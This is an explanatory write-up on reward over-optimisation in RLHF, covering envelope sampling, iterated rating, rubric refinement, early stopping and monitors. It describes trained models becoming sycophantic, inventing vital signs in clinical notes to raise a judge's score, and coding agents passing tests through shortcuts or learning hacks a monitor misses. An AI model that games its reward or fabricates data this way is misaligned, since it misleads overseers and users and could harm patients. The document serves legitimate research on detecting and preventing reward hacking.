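Dandapanthula and colleagues developed a method for this, called envelope sampling, which they used to correct their clinical judge. It fits into a procedure with three steps:

1. Draw n outputs from some distribution ρ and have experts rate them.
2. Use the ratings to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric.
3. Train the reference policy on the corrected judge.

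Designers often draw the outputs from the reference policy itself. To find a better choice of ρ, let h be the experts' rating of an output and r the corrected judge's score. The regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the policy that training on h would have produced, counting expected true reward minus the KL penalty. It satisfies

regret ≤ (β/2) · coverage · Var_ρ(h − r)

The variance is the recalibration error, the disagreement that remains between the corrected judge and the experts on outputs drawn from ρ. Coverage is the largest value of π_t(x)/ρ(x) over all outputs x and all t between 0 and 1, where π_t is the policy trained on the mixture (1 − t)r + th.

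The proof shows that the regret equals β times the integral of (1 − t) · Var(h − r) from t = 0 to 1, with the variance taken under π_t. This variance is at most the coverage times the variance under ρ, and the integral of 1 − t over the same range is 1/2.

In the opening example, suppose the overrated outputs deserve one point less than everything else, so the judge overrates them by 2 points. Under the reference policy, the variance of this error is only 0.004, which makes the judge look accurate. But training can make these outputs 750 times as common, so the coverage is about 750. If ρ instead draws the overrated outputs half the time, the coverage is at most 2 and the variance is 1. The bound falls from 12 to 8, which is still large, but the designer can now see the error in the ratings and correct it.

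The designer can't calculate the coverage in advance, because it depends on h and on a corrected judge that doesn't exist yet. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that both lie within a range around the judge's current scores. For each output, they find the highest probability that training could give it under any reward in that range. The envelope is the distribution proportional to these highest probabilities.

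For example, suppose the highest probabilities for three outputs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The envelope draws them 45, 30 and 25 percent of the time, so the ratio is 2 for each. Any other distribution must draw at least one of them less often, so that output's ratio exceeds 2. The envelope therefore minimises the worst-case coverage.

### Drawing samples from the envelope

The highest probability has a simple formula. Let s be an output's probability after training on the uncorrected judge. The highest probability is then

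s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−βσ))

where σ is the most that a correction could raise this output's reward relative to the others. The designer sets σ through two limits, one on the variance of the corrections and one on the difference between the largest and the smallest.

To sample from the envelope, the designer first trains a trial policy on the uncorrected judge, then draws outputs from that policy and accepts each one with a probability proportional to the formula divided by s. This rejection sampling favours outputs that are still rare under the trial policy.

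Rejection sampling can be very slow. In a simulation with only five possible outputs, it would have needed about 240,000 draws for each accepted one. An alternative is to train the policy further with a bonus for rare outputs, which in theory leads exactly to the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues have tested this alternative only on problems small enough to list every output.

They also calculate how many ratings the envelope saves in a simple case. The policy has one good output and K bad ones, whose total probability under the reference policy is ε. The judge overrates every bad output, and each expert rating corrects the score of only the output rated, so the designer has to find all K bad outputs.

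With K = 10 and ε = 0.001, sampling from the reference policy takes about 29,000 ratings on average. Even a sampler that drew only bad outputs, all equally often, would take about 29. With enough optimisation pressure, the envelope gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/22, so sampling from it takes at most about 64. These figures overstate how many ratings real judges need, because one example of invented vital signs can lead to a rule against all invented vital signs.

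### Two experiments

In a test of sycophancy, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge was instructed to reward agreement with the user. With only two possible outputs per question, Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the effect of training exactly.

The model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time before training, and optimising the judge at β = 4 raised this to 37.7 percent. After 256 ratings of the original model's answers, the error was still above 33 percent, because 97 percent of those answers were correct and gave no information about the judge's flaw. Half of the answers from the envelope were wrong, and 256 ratings lowered the error to 2.1 percent. Finding and correcting every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from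 the original model.

In the clinical experiment, a language model rewrote the completeness judge's rubric after seeing 8 rated notes, and the note-writing model was then trained on the corrected judge for 128 updates. Before training, 1.6 percent of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After training, 19.8 percent did when the 8 rated notes came from the reference policy, and 1.0 percent did when they came from the envelope.

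The average quality rating was 0.563 with ordinary notes and 0.658 with envelope notes, compared with 0.651 before training. The envelope therefore prevented the damage but barely improved the notes. The size of its advantage is uncertain because 26 of the 38 bad notes behind the 19.8 percent figure came from one of the three training runs, although all three runs did worse than the untrained model.

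The rubrics based on ordinary notes also penalized unsupported findings, but they only capped or reduced the score for an invented vital sign, while the rubrics based on envelope notes gave it the lowest possible score. Even with the weaker penalty, training made notes with invented vital signs more common.

The clinical experiment used a language model in place of physicians throughout, so the results don't show that physicians would prefer the notes. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's scores, an assumption designers usually can't verify. If the judge is wrong by more than the designers allowed for, the envelope may put too little weight on the outputs that matter.

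### Is the reweighting necessary?

A simpler method is to rate the trial policy's outputs without reweighting. In the clinical experiment, this worked about as well as the envelope. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 with the envelope and 29 with ordinary sampling. The simpler method and the envelope had 17 of their 24 rated notes in common, so their results could hardly have differed much.

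Reweighting matters more when the judge overrates some bad outputs much more than others. In one simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, when all of them deserved −1. The trial policy almost always produced the first, so rating its outputs corrected only that score, and training could still exploit the other three. Regret stayed above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 without correction. With the envelope, 64 ratings brought it below 0.2.

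### Rating new outputs after each round

Designers can also repeat the whole process, collecting new ratings of the latest policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters and compared the policy's answers for 1,000 instructions.

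In the first round, the larger model's average score for the policy fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from its original version each round, the score in the fourth round stayed positive at similar KL divergences. This was true even when each reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better still.

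The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

Repeated rating takes more work than envelope sampling because every round needs new labels and a full training run. Each round can also miss errors that the latest policy doesn't exploit, as the trial policy missed three of the four bad outputs in the simulation.

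### Rubrics built from excellent answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward's accuracy matters most among the best responses. To see why, suppose the reference policy's responses are ranked from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Two graders score the responses by rank, but one reverses the order of the top half and the other reverses the order of the bottom half. Both graders put 75 percent of random pairs in the right order.

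At an optimisation pressure of 10, a perfect grader and the grader that reverses the bottom half both lead to an average true rank of 0.90, to two decimal places. The grader that reverses the top half leads to only 0.60, because training makes high-scoring responses much more common and almost eliminates the rest. Overall accuracy on preference pairs does not reveal this difference in training results.

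The method starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes for each prompt. The method then scores a pool of answers from strong language models, takes the two with the highest scores, and asks GPT-4.1 to add criteria that distinguish them. In one medical example, two answers had tied with 18 points out of 20. The new rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the answers mentioned such imaging.

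The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these rubrics. With the original rubrics, it beat a stronger version of the same model on 21.7 percent of medical prompts. After four rounds of refining the rubrics with answers from varied models, that rose to 34.4 percent, and its score on the HealthBench test rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In the finance experiment, the win rate rose from 37.2 to 49.6 percent.

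On pairs of high-quality answers, the rubrics' accuracy rose from 40.3 to 47.9 percent. These figures are below 50 percent partly because ties count as errors. Over-optimisation also started later in long training runs, but it still occurred.

The theory assumes that equally good responses get equal scores, so it does not cover a judge that scores a note with invented vital signs above other notes of the same quality. The answers used to refine the rubrics also came from other models, so they may not contain the tricks that the trained policy will learn. Envelope sampling is a direct way to search for those tricks, so it can complement a rubric that is better at recognising excellent answers.

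### Keeping a second evaluator out of the reward

None of these methods finds every error, so designers also need to watch the training run. One check is to score saved versions of the policy with an evaluator that is not part of the reward. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for stopping runs early. When a rule based on a separate evaluation stopped a run, the policy was hacking its reward 98.3 percent of the time, and the rule stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught 38.3 percent of the hacking runs and stopped 24.7 percent of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same point in both.

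Early stopping can also work better than applying a penalty throughout training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports higher win rates from using a hacking detector to choose when to stop than from training with an ordinary KL penalty.

This check fails if the second evaluator has the same flaws as the surrogate, which was the problem with OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained an ordinary reward model on GPT-4.1's preferences and also used GPT-4.1 to judge the policy's win rate. Adding answers from a stronger model to the training data raised the win rate from 26.8 to 30.7 percent, but the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 0.30. A designer who relied on the win rate alone would have seen an improvement.

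For programs, the second evaluator can be a set of hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, found three cases where an agent's shortcut passed both the visible and hidden tests because the test cases were poorly distributed. Hidden tests can also wrongly flag a legitimate solution, for example because it is too slow or misses an unusual case.

A designer who repeatedly uses the second evaluator to choose between saved versions also starts to select for that evaluator's errors. Keeping another evaluation for the final decision is safer.

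### Comparing surrogate and task scores

If the designer can measure the task reward on a sample of outputs, the gap between the proxy and the task reward is a more direct warning. The table shows the clinical models trained on judges that the researchers had corrected with ordinary notes. The completeness score comes from the original judge, and the other two columns from the reference model that stood in for physicians.

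| Training updates | Completeness score | Quality rating | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.860 | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| 128 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |

After 32 updates, all three measures had improved slightly. By 64 updates, the completeness score was still rising but quality had fallen below its starting level. An early check would have missed this decline, so the designer needs to repeat the comparison throughout training.

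Small samples make the gap hard to see. If 1 percent of notes have a serious fault, a check of 64 notes will miss it 53 percent of the time. Averages can also hide a growing difference between surrogate and task scores on a few high-scoring outputs. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of the two scores. In every round, the distributions moved apart again late in training, even when the averages were close.

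### Training without the surrogate

A rising task score doesn't show that the surrogate caused the improvement. To find out, the designer needs a similar run without it.

In the medical experiments in *Chasing the Tail*, training on the original rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 0.172 to 0.300. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's answers also scored 0.300, and it had a higher win rate, at 25.8 percent compared with 21.7 percent. In finance, the original rubrics did much better than imitation, with a win rate of 37.2 percent compared with 26.0 percent. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, because switching to imitation changed the training method as well as removing the rubric.

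*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses closer comparisons, including the model before training, a model trained with the loophole removed, and a model trained with the loophole but no monitor. The designer can then separate the effects of ordinary training, the loophole and the monitor.

An extra run may be expensive, and a single pair of runs can mislead when results vary as much as they did in the clinical experiment. If the task reward is very sparse, the policy may learn nothing without the surrogate. The comparison would then show that the surrogate helps the policy learn something, but not whether a better surrogate would avoid its side effects.

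### Having experts review the highest-scoring outputs

Experts can also read the outputs that the surrogate scores highest. The completeness judge gave 18 out of 18 to one of the clinical notes that Dandapanthula and colleagues selected for rating. The doctor had said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and other precise values. The reference model counted six invented values. An expert would need the transcript to notice them, because the note looks plausible on its own.

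When there are too many outputs for experts to read, a language model can pick out suspicious ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* uses a monitor that rates each output from 0 to 10, and sets the threshold to flag about 5 percent of honest outputs. If 1 output in 1,000 is a hack and the monitor catches every hack, it still raises about 50 false alarms for each one. As hacking becomes more common, a larger share of the flagged outputs are real hacks, but by then the policy has already learned to hack.

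Developers can also let a monitor change the reward. When the coding model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) was trained, a language-model judge examined solutions that had passed the tests, and those it classed as hacks earned zero. This removes the incentive for hacks that the judge detects, but the policy can learn to produce hacks that the judge misses, so the judge is no longer an independent check. The model's developers also looked for nearly identical solutions with different grades, which can reveal a grading fault without an expert having to decide which solution is better.

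Designers can prepare for some of these faults before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which previously documented loopholes a policy exploits when it trains against a particular judge. Screening for known loopholes can't rule out new ones, so the designer still has to look at the policy's outputs.

Reviewing only the highest-scoring outputs can miss faults that the surrogate overrates less, as well as good outputs that it scores too low. A random sample of outputs from the same saved version of the policy helps reveal faults that have become common. If reviewers find the policy exploiting an error in the reward, the designer should correct the reward and restart training from an earlier version, because Wolf and colleagues found that badly over-optimised policies were hard to recover even with a better reward model.
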